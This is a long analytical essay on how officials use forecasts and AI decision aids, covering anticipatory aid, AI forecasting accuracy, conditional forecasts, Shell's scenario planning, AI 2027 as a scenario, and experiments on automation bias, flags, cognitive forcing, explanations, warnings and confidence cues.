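Suppose a ministry receives warnings of violence in 100 places, 40 of which would become violent if nobody intervened. It sends mediators to all 100. They prevent violence in 20 of the 40, and fighting breaks out in the other 20. An auditor who compares the warnings with events will count 80 false alarms, although only 60 of the places would have stayed peaceful without mediators.

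The auditor would see the same figures if the mediators had achieved nothing and only 20 places had been in danger. So the ministry can't tell from the record whether it has a good warning system and effective mediators, or neither. If the ministry retrains the model on this record, the model will rate similar places as fairly safe. The mediators may then go elsewhere, and the violence may return. VioGén has the same problem when a police guard prevents an attack.

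Flood warnings are easier to check because sandbags and cash do not change the rainfall. An agency can compare the forecast with the river level even if nobody was hurt. But if nobody died because families had already left, the public may think the flood was never dangerous.

Kayyem wants officials to judge disaster management by the harm avoided. In her example, 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000 would be a success. Harm avoided is the right measure, but the 100,000 is an estimate of something that didn't happen, and it often comes from the agency claiming the success. Comparisons with similar places that received no early help would be more convincing. If an agency can't afford to cover every district at once, it could draw lots to decide which districts get a plan first, then compare them with those still waiting.

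### Forecasting with a good assistant and a bad one

Outside anticipatory aid, officials more often receive forecasts in words. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, told the Harvard Kennedy School conference that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An official whose threshold for acting is 40% cannot apply it to such a phrase and needs a number that she has reason to trust.

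Language models can now supply such numbers to anyone. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how their help affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online predicted six quantities for the end of December, and could consult a chatbot as they worked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, Tetlock's term for the most accurate human forecasters. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

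Each number in the table is an average error, measured against how widely the control group's errors varied on that question. Lower is better.

| Quantity to predict | Control group | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
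| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions are 41% and 29%, and the good assistant is significantly better. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave that question out after seeing the results, so the second comparison is weaker evidence.

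When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Its forecast for flights was 46% too high, while the good one's was 4% too low. Yet people who used the biased assistant forecast flights better than those who used the good one. Most of them evidently did not copy the number it gave when asked directly. They may have received other numbers in conversation, or used it to find out roughly how many planes fly on a normal day.

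Even the biased assistant probably helped because few people have any idea of the Bitcoin network's computing power, and guesses can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The assistant's answer was 57% too high, which is much closer. An answer with that much error would be much less help to a caseworker or an analyst who already has a sensible estimate and could be pulled away from it.

The experiment compared groups and did not ask people for a forecast before they consulted the assistant. It therefore can't measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first forecast towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Every group had a chatbot, including the control group, which had one partly so that everyone would spend some effort on the questions.

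If all of a ministry's advisers consult the same assistant, their forecasts may also err in the same direction. When ten people make independent errors, some guess too high and others too low, so their average is often better than most of the individual forecasts. If the assistant leads all ten to guess too high, averaging does not remove the error. Schoenegger and colleagues expected to find this effect, but their data did not consistently show it.

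### How accurate AI forecasters are in 2026

In a 2023 tournament that Schoenegger and colleagues describe, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median human forecaster and could not be shown to do better than guessing. In February 2026, the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus said AI models were still not as good as professional forecasters. The platform projected that they might overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

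AI forecasters seem to be improving faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on a changing set of questions, concluded in July 2026 that the two performed equally well. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

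Parity here means that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Stories about betting profits are even weaker evidence, because among so many traders a few will have extraordinary runs, and newspapers report those. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history.

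Still, on the short-range questions used in forecasting tournaments, an official who overrides a good AI forecaster on instinct will probably do worse than one who defers to it. On longer-range questions, the forecaster's explanation may be more useful than its probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, how likely it was that the United States would halve its rate of colds and similar infections by 2040. Within five minutes the program gave a probability of 7% and a list of reasons. These included the fact that more than 200 viruses cause colds, and the lack of routine case counts in the country, which would make a halving hard to demonstrate even if it happened.

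A donor who reads only the 7% is using the forecast as a prediction and may drop the project. A donor who also reads the explanation may use it to find a question to work on, and decide to pay for a way of counting colds first, because nobody could judge any project of this kind without one.

### What will happen if a law passes, and because it passes

Ministers usually want to know what a decision would change. A conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an outcome if some other event happens, can mislead them about this even though it seems to answer the question. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5, a language model, put the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage at about 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and at about 8% if it did not.

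According to the explanation that came with these numbers, the model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing because the government and Congress opposed it. If it passed anyway, some shock had probably forced them to accept it, and the same shock would account for the damage. Someone who read the numbers as advice would instead conclude that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

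A made-up example with 1,000 possible futures shows how this works. In 100 of them, a serious accident happens early in the year. Politicians then usually pass a safety law, which they seldom do otherwise. The last column gives the chance of a disaster later that year.

| Early accident? | Safety law | Futures | Later disasters | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Passes | 80 | 40 | 50% |
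| Yes | Does not pass | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No | Passes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| No | Does not pass | 880 | 88 | 10% |

Disaster follows in 41 of the 100 futures where the law passes and in 100 of the 900 where it doesn't. An honest forecaster would therefore put the chance of disaster at 41% if the law passes and 11% if it doesn't. Yet the law reduces the danger whether or not there has been an accident. If politicians passed it in all 1,000 futures, 95 would end in disaster (50 after an accident and 45 without one), or 9.5%. If they never passed it, 150 would, or 15%. The law therefore cuts the risk by more than a third, but a minister who compared 41% with 11% would reject it.

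Both conditional forecasts are correct, so a more accurate forecaster would not help this minister. She has to ask what effect the law would have in her actual situation. The explanation given with Opus 5's forecasts contained the clue, and an official who acted on the two numbers without reading it would make a commission error, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen.

FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecasting program to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the result of each option as a separate hypothetical. The company thinks this works only if one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation considering a grant fits these conditions well, but Congress doesn't, and FutureSearch admits it has not solved its own example of the pause.

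The company's track record comes from ordinary questions, and it supports the new method mostly by arguing that the program's reasoning resembles a good adviser's. Proper evidence would be hard to get, because a foundation that funds a project never learns what would have happened without the money. But the foundation could choose among borderline applications by lottery, then check whether the funded projects outperformed the others by as much as the program had predicted.

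AI systems that do well in forecasting tournaments may not do as well even on simple conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts the writer consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

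### Scenarios at Shell

Some decisions depend on so many uncertain events that no single probability is much use. Oil companies faced this problem in the early 1970s, when a refinery took years to build and nobody knew what oil would cost by the time it opened. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is the best-known account of an alternative, scenario planning. Pierre Wack was a senior planner at Royal Dutch/Shell, which had previously worked from detailed six-year forecasts that assumed steady growth.

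The first scenarios from Wack's team combined obvious uncertainties, such as whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Managers learned little from them. Wack complains that most companies stop at this stage, with one scenario for oil at $20 a barrel and another for oil at $40.

The team then looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet arrived. Wack's example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that the river will rise at the foot of the Himalayas within two days, and in cities downstream a few days later.

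The planners studied each oil-exporting country's reserves and its ability to spend more income. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the money from pumping as much as the West wanted. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No large exporter had both the oil and a reason to keep expanding production, and demand for imports was growing quickly. The planners concluded that exporters would restrict supply and prices would jump.

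Shell's managers were used to expansion and did not want to hear this. So in 1972 the planners also wrote scenarios in which the world had enough energy, and spelled out what each would require. One, which became known as the "three miracles", required large oil discoveries in every region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves for customers abroad, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity.

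The presentations went well, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that managers base decisions on a mental picture of how the business works, and that a report will not affect what they do unless it changes that picture. He therefore set out to get managers to question their picture and rebuild it themselves. He wrote that the scenarios focused "less on figures and more on insight".

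This clearly describes orienting use, but Shell's scenarios also contained a strong forecast. By 1973, the planners had dropped the scenarios without a disruption and treated a large price rise as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Aid agencies also account for the cost of acting in vain when they set their triggers.

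The 1972 scenarios had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. For a company deciding whether to build more refineries, getting the direction right mattered much more than the error in the date.

Wack is describing his own department's success, and the story is famous partly because the forecast came true. We also can't tell from the article how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that later scenarios at Shell had a deeper influence, even though they were perhaps less brilliant, because senior leaders were more involved in them and the company redesigned its planning system around them. If they are right, a more accurate scenario isn't necessarily more useful.

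### How far scenarios can guide a choice

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) stresses that scenarios are not predictions. How officials can use a set of them depends largely on how much the scenarios differ.

When credible forecasts nearly agree, an official can look for the best decision, as an aid agency does with a flood trigger. Often the forecasts disagree, but within limits. Published estimates of the world's energy demand in 2050, for example, have differed by factors of two to four. No single plan is then best, but a government can look for one that works tolerably in every case, such as a power line that would be useful whether demand doubles or stays flat.

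Sometimes people don't agree on the range of plausible outcomes. Predictions about human enhancement, for example, have ranged from paradise to catastrophe, and no plan suits both. These predictions can still show what the people making them hope for, fear and assume today, which may make public debate clearer. But a minister who cites one as the reason for a decision probably decided before consulting it.

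Energy researchers reached a similar view about their computer models. Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982) note in *Modeling for insights, not numbers* that many people thought models should provide understanding more than precise-looking projections, and that being preoccupied with detailed results had reduced the models' influence on policy. For example, a model may project that a fuel tax will cut petrol use by 7.3% in ten years. The decimal place is of little use, but a minister who understands that the effect is slow because people keep their cars for years knows to expect disappointing results at first and not to cancel the tax because of them.

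### AI 2027 as a story and as a forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is hard to classify as either a scenario or a forecast. It tells a story, with specific dates, in which AI companies use their systems to speed up their own research and machines surpass people at nearly everything by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, far more than would read a table of probabilities. The group said its own median estimates were somewhat later than the dates in the story.

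They later graded its early claims against events, as one would grade a forecast. This was a fair test because the story had named dates and quantities, which few scenario writers do. But the grades need careful reading, because a story can be the most likely single path and still probably be wrong. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

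Scenarios are also hard to score when their timing is wrong. If events follow a scenario in the right order but at half the speed, nearly every dated claim will be false, although its causal explanation may be right. A reader who grades only the dates would reject the whole scenario, as a strict scorer would have rejected Shell's. But if the authors can always plead a delay, their scenario can never be shown to be wrong. A fairer method would score the order and pace of events separately, using probabilities the authors wrote down beforehand.

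How much the errors in *AI 2027* matter depends on how people use the scenario. An official might read it and ask whether anyone outside the AI companies knows what their unreleased systems can do, which is worth asking whether the crucial year is 2027 or 2037. A foundation that spent its whole endowment by the end of 2027 because of the scenario would be using it as a prediction, and would need the date to be right.

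### Questions nobody asked, and answers nobody scores

People who have tried to bring forecasting into government complain that forecasters spend weeks wording a question precisely and little time finding out whether any official needs the answer. A health minister may receive a forecast that a virus has a 35% chance of reaching ten countries by June, when she needs to know whether her hospitals will run out of beds and what would slow the virus down. Officials often can't name the right question themselves because they don't know which of many dangers to examine.

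Some leading forecasting researchers accept much of this. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the Harvard conference that researchers tend to start from the academic literature but should start from questions policymakers care about.

Scenarios and insights are much harder to check against what happened than numerical forecasts are, though they seem to meet the complaint. Tetlock argues that prominent experts have little to gain from giving numbers, because a wrong number can damage their standing. A set of four scenarios protects them even better than a vague phrase, because one of the four will usually resemble what happened, and the ministry will remember that one and forget the others. Vague scenarios can also suit politicians, who may choose whichever one supports what they already wanted to do.

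This objection is strong against unscored scenarios, but it doesn't apply to every attempt to direct attention. Shell's planners predicted a price rise and could have been proved wrong. Other scenario writers could list a few events expected by set dates in each scenario, with a probability for each event, so that officials can later check which scenario is unfolding and whether its writers understood it. Huntington's *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, written long after the paper on insights, lists checks against past periods as one way to evaluate a policy model.

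Researchers could separately test how scenarios affect attention, much as the Colorado trial did with hotline teams. They could give scenarios to a random half of a ministry's planning teams, then present every team with the same unexpected crisis and record what each team asks about and which weaknesses it finds. Wack made a rough measurement of this kind when he checked how many of Shell's decision centres had responded.

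AI systems may soon take over part of the work of choosing questions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* cites a co-founder of Mantic, which sells an AI forecasting system and has worked for the British government, as saying that the most advanced systems can now write their own forecasting questions as well as answer them. A ministry can score the answers once events are known, but it has no comparable way to score the choice of questions. If the system's list omits a danger, officials who rely on it may not notice the omission until the danger occurs.

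## Design experiments: flags, advice, timing, explanations and warnings

Anyone who shows people a forecast has to choose how to display it, when to display it and what to include with it. Field studies seldom isolate the effects of these choices, although research on Kentucky's bail reform came close. In experiments, researchers can change one feature at a time and decide when the tool will be wrong, but they usually have to use volunteers and an artificial task.

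### A flag or a move in chess

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared attention signals (flags) with action signals (advice) in chess, where a program can find the best move and measure how good a player's move was. They recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the program revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as critical. In the rest, players had no help.

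Flags and advice were both better than no help. Advice improved the move at the critical moment more than a flag did, but players who had received advice made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. After a flag, players thought more carefully and played better on later moves. Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of advice, because an expert who knows there is something to find can usually find it. Weaker players gained less from flags because they may still miss it after a long search.

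The researchers think advice reduced the players' effort and left them unprepared for what came next. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant who admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the suggested moves "without calculating".

Another possibility is that the advice led players into positions that were too hard for them. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program's best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which a person may not find. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of the time for a computer but only 45% for a club player, who must follow it with six exact moves. A simpler move might win 60% of the time for the same player. Recommending the sacrifice would then be bad advice for this player, even though it is the stronger move when followed up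 correctly. Narayanan and colleagues propose choosing advice according to how people are likely to continue.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at moments when the player would have found the best move without advice. The position afterwards is the same either way, so worse play from that point would suggest that the player had stopped thinking. Researchers can't observe what an advised player would have chosen alone, but they could estimate it from the player's strength and the difficulty of the move.

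The program's advice was highly accurate, so the players who followed it were not making commission errors. The experiment therefore measures a drawback of correct advice. It does not show how players would respond to wrong advice or a missing flag. A player who learns that the program marks every critical moment may relax the rest of the time, much as a nurse may skip a check because no alert has appeared.

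The result may not carry over to a series of separate cases either. Each move in chess shapes the position the player faces next, whereas a judge's bail decision doesn't change the next defendant's case. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that a loan officer who gets used to recommendations may struggle with an unusual application that the system fails to flag. This is plausible, but the officer would have to have lost habits or skills, which takes longer than a game of chess. They also accept that advice is better when there is no time to think, as when two aircraft are about to collide.

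The Colorado hotline score was closer to a flag than to advice, because it didn't include a recommendation on whether to investigate. The players chose better moves after a flag, which fits the idea that such a score can improve decisions by making people look more carefully.

### Making people think first

A designer can make everyone answer before seeing the tool's output, as in the aircraft and pathology experiments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's quick judgements to make them think.

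The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate the swap would cut and how similar the flavours were. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

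The first two rows of the table give the researchers' figures for how often people picked the right ingredient. The third row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong (a quarter of questions) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on these questions than they would have without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have accepted less of the AI's good advice.

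Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. With the rates in the table, a pause raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the tool is wrong and lowers it by five when the tool is right, so it improves accuracy overall only if the tool is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. If a better tool were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the pause would prevent about ten errors in those cases and cause about 48 in the other 950. This is only a rough guide, because the five-point loss could be due to chance and people might treat a more accurate tool differently. An office may still choose to use the pause if following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

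Pauses also take time. A caseworker who waits 30 seconds on each of 60 files loses half an hour a day. Participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that protected them best, but this drawback looks fairly small. On average, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce people's trust in the system or their willingness to use it often.

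The researchers also compared participants who enjoy mental effort with the rest. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it found the complete answer, including the best substitute, 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. The rest did so 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

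None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first. Answering early can also make people reluctant to change their answer. In an emergency medicine experiment reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide against a countdown whether patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recommendation appeared only after a recorded description of the case had finished, and many participants had already answered by then. In about 66 instances, a participant had chosen the wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared, and the participant switched to the right answer in only 15 of them.

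Wrong recommendations did little damage, since participants switched to a wrong answer only twice after receiving one. However, they also switched to a wrong answer 15 times after a correct recommendation, so some of the switching probably had nothing to do with the advice. Participants also chose when to answer. Those who answered early may have been more confident, so requiring everyone to answer early might not make them equally unwilling to change their answers.

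*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies these designs to writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. This is a particular danger on a busy hospital ward, so a forced pause is much better suited to a weekly meeting about difficult files.

### Why explanations often fail

An explanation should let people see when a prediction has a faulty basis. A caseworker who reads that a family's score is high because of six earlier reports can check the reports and find that they concern a different family. But checking takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues think people often skip it and treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

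A laboratory experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. Yet their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Both results can be true because wrong predictions are usually the minority. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. If explanations persuade people to accept two more of its right answers and two more of its wrong ones, accuracy stays the same, but the acceptance rate rises by 2.5 percentage points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. An office that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations were harmless, although its staff had become worse at telling good advice from bad.

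This pattern needs confirmation because the researchers looked for it only after finding that reliance had changed and accuracy had not. They also found that people took much longer to decide with the most persuasive explanations. Taking longer is poor evidence that someone is checking the reasoning, because the person may just be reading a longer argument for the wrong answer.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people working with AI and found no significant difference in joint performance with and without explanations, according to Vicente and Matute (2026) in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. This is the broadest evidence that adding an explanation is not enough to improve performance. But the result is an average, so some explanations could still help and others do harm.

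Results from radiology suggest that the format of a model's advice affects how well people use it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news report, describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists used a language model's advice in different formats. They diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step, which also helped them judge when to rely on it. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, even though doctors use such lists all the time.

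One likely reason is that a radiologist can compare each step with the image. If a step mentions fluid around the lung and the image shows none, the radiologist can see the error. A list of five plausible diseases offers less to check, and it looks like a careful colleague's work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If so, designers should judge an explanation by how quickly it lets someone catch a mistake. The list of earlier reports would help with this, but a statement that "household factors" raised the score would not.

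People may also need a reason to use the explanation. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a diabetes-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The guided reflection also forced people to pause, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

### Telling people that the tool makes mistakes

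A warning takes less work to produce than an explanation because the designer can write one sentence and show it to everyone. Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments with a made-up disease. Participants classified tissue samples that contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Most people could do this well without help.

In the first experiment, 175 university students classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers told one group that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake.

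Students who were given no error or accuracy rate followed the wrong recommendations more often as the task went on. By the last five of the ten misleading samples, they were making significantly more errors than the group that knew 20% of the recommendations were wrong. The results don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The "80% correct" group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, and its difference from the "20% wrong" group was well within the range of chance (p = 0.997). Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which the paper cites, found that people accepted fewer recommendations when they were given either an error rate or an accuracy rate.

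The first experiment also gives little evidence that a warning stops people from learning the AI's bias. After the AI was removed, the groups did not differ significantly on the kind of sample it had got wrong. They also responded similarly to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The group given no figure classified these in the direction of the AI's bias 54% of the time, and the other two groups did so 45% and 46% of the time.

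The second experiment, with 198 participants, offers better support for warnings. A general message that AI can make errors and be biased made participants less likely to keep making its mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third, with 243 participants, the warning again gave some protection, but people who had the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. People could already do this task well without the AI.

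The students' estimates of the AI's error rate help explain why a general warning has limited value. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. The group given no figure estimated 22%, which was closer than either other group's estimate, yet it followed the wrong advice most. A person can know how often a tool fails without knowing when it has failed. All ten mistakes involved samples with a slight majority of light cells, so a warning about that kind of sample would have been more useful than a percentage.

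A general warning can do harm when people perform worse than the tool and can't spot its mistakes, because it may only lead them to override good advice more often.

### A traffic light for doctors

A confidence cue goes further than a general warning by indicating how far to trust each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, a cue similar to Vicente and Matute's warning, as well as a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation. The control group saw only the recommendations.

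According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 85% and 60%, the average would be 80%, so the light would be red.

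Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score weights all six cases equally and the whole gain came from the three with planted errors, the gain in those three was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues may have prevented much of that loss. This comparison is uncertain because the interval is wide and the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the light and how much from the accuracy figure.

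The planted errors may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. A model can often detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a sound recommendation, but it is less likely to detect one that it would make itself, and one of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1. If all three were trained on similar medical texts, they may make the same mistake, and their ratings may produce a green light for a wrong answer.

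Doctors could then end up deferring to the light. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and 80 of those have a red light. Doctors catch half of the mistakes without the light. With it, they catch nine out of ten under a red light but only one in ten under the other colours, because they have stopped checking those recommendations.

| Colour of the light | Wrong recommendations | Caught without the light | Caught with the light |
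|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 40 | 72 |
| Orange or green | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 74 |

The light helps overall, since doctors catch 74 mistakes instead of 50. But they now miss 18 of the 20 mistakes that don't get a red light, compared with 10 before. The additional misses are omission errors caused by a tool added to prevent commission errors. The total leaves out correct recommendations that doctors reject because of a mistaken red light.

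To test for this, researchers could randomly give some wrong recommendations a green light and some correct ones a red light, then check whether doctors still notice the evidence in the case. They would have to use written cases, because doing this with patients would be unethical. A hospital could at least compare how long doctors spend on charts with each colour, and have a second doctor review a random sample of the green ones.

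Other evidence on confidence cues is mixed. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people used an AI first without extra support and then with one of several kinds. Displays of the AI's confidence seemed to help them follow its correct suggestions and resist its wrong ones, though practice may account for some of the improvement. But in Buçinca's experiment, a message about the AI's confidence gave no significant advantage over an explanation alone. A confidence cue can help only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. High confidence in a wrong answer will make that answer more persuasive.

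### Less effort with a better tool

Improving a model to prevent bad advice may lead people to pay less attention. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known but not obvious from the applications. In Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

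A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if people check it less carefully. Suppose one tool is right on 75 of 100 applications. Recruiters who distrust it check carefully, correct 15 of its 25 mistakes and wrongly overrule four of its right answers, so they finish with 86 correct decisions. Another tool is right on 85 of 100. Recruiters who trust it correct only one mistake and introduce another, so they finish with 85.

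Falling effort makes decisions worse only when the tool's improvement is smaller than what people used to add. If a third tool is right on 95 of the 100 applications, a recruiter who copies it without reading anything will do better than both groups. Even when decisions do get worse, an employer might prefer the second tool, because 85 correct decisions with hardly any work may be better than 86 with a great deal.

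Inattention alone does not explain why the recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, because anyone who copies a tool performs as well as the tool. Either this AI was less accurate than an unaided recruiter, or the recruiters overrode it in the wrong cases. If they overrode it in the wrong cases, they would have done better by deferring more, and the usual advice to think for themselves would help only if they also learned when to do so.

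Few employers would buy a worse model to keep their staff attentive. An office could instead insert a few old cases with known outcomes and wrong scores into the queue, tell staff that it does this, and show them afterwards which ones they missed. Staff would then have a reason to keep checking even if real errors were rare. The office would have to remove these cases before anyone acted on them, and reviewing them would take time away from real cases.

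### Higher stakes and personal responsibility

Experiments give little support for the idea that people check more carefully when more is at stake. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people tended to follow an AI even when it was wrong, and that higher stakes made no significant difference. If anything, participants with more at stake gave up correct answers more often, although they took longer to decide. People who care more about the result may seek more reassurance, which the AI's answer provides.

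*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to say they did not know an answer when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In one of its studies, access to the advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and higher stakes did not significantly change this loss. This is worrying for forecasting because admitting ignorance often leads an official to ask for another report or put off a decision that can wait.

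People who are accountable for their decisions expect to have to justify them to someone, which makes accountability different from higher stakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which accountability reduced omission and commission errors only when participants were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants who were accountable for tracking a target, or for nothing, made more errors with the automated aid, apparently because people put their effort into what they expected to be questioned about.

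An employer who wants staff to check a score should therefore hold them responsible for the quality of the decision. Many offices instead ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the tool, so a worker who accepts a bad score doesn't have to explain why. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such rules make disagreement burdensome and gradually discourage it. An office could make this fairer by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the worker agreed with the tool.

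Accountability can also push people towards less embarrassing mistakes. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes a study of tennis officials after the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can show whether a ball was in or out. The officials generally became more accurate, but they also let more borderline balls go uncalled because they feared a public correction. Bail judges have a similar reason to prefer whichever mistake nobody can prove. To avoid this, reviewers would have to look for both kinds of error, including those nobody complained about.

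### Questions and counter-evidence on the screen

Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to add "epistemic friction", meaning features that make people think about an output before they act on it. One of their proposals is the reflection machine, which presents the user with questions. It might display a note that a patient's results are inconsistent, or a question about which less likely disease would explain them. The other is the defeater, a signal that a particular output may be unreliable, which requires the user to look at other evidence before deciding.

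When the loan officer accepts a high-risk label for an applicant with irregular gig income, a reflection machine might show him a question about what the applicant's income looks like over a full year. A defeater would show him a warning that the model was trained on very few gig workers, and would block him from continuing until he had looked at the bank statements. The defeater gives him a specific reason to doubt the score, which he would have to find himself if he saw only the question.

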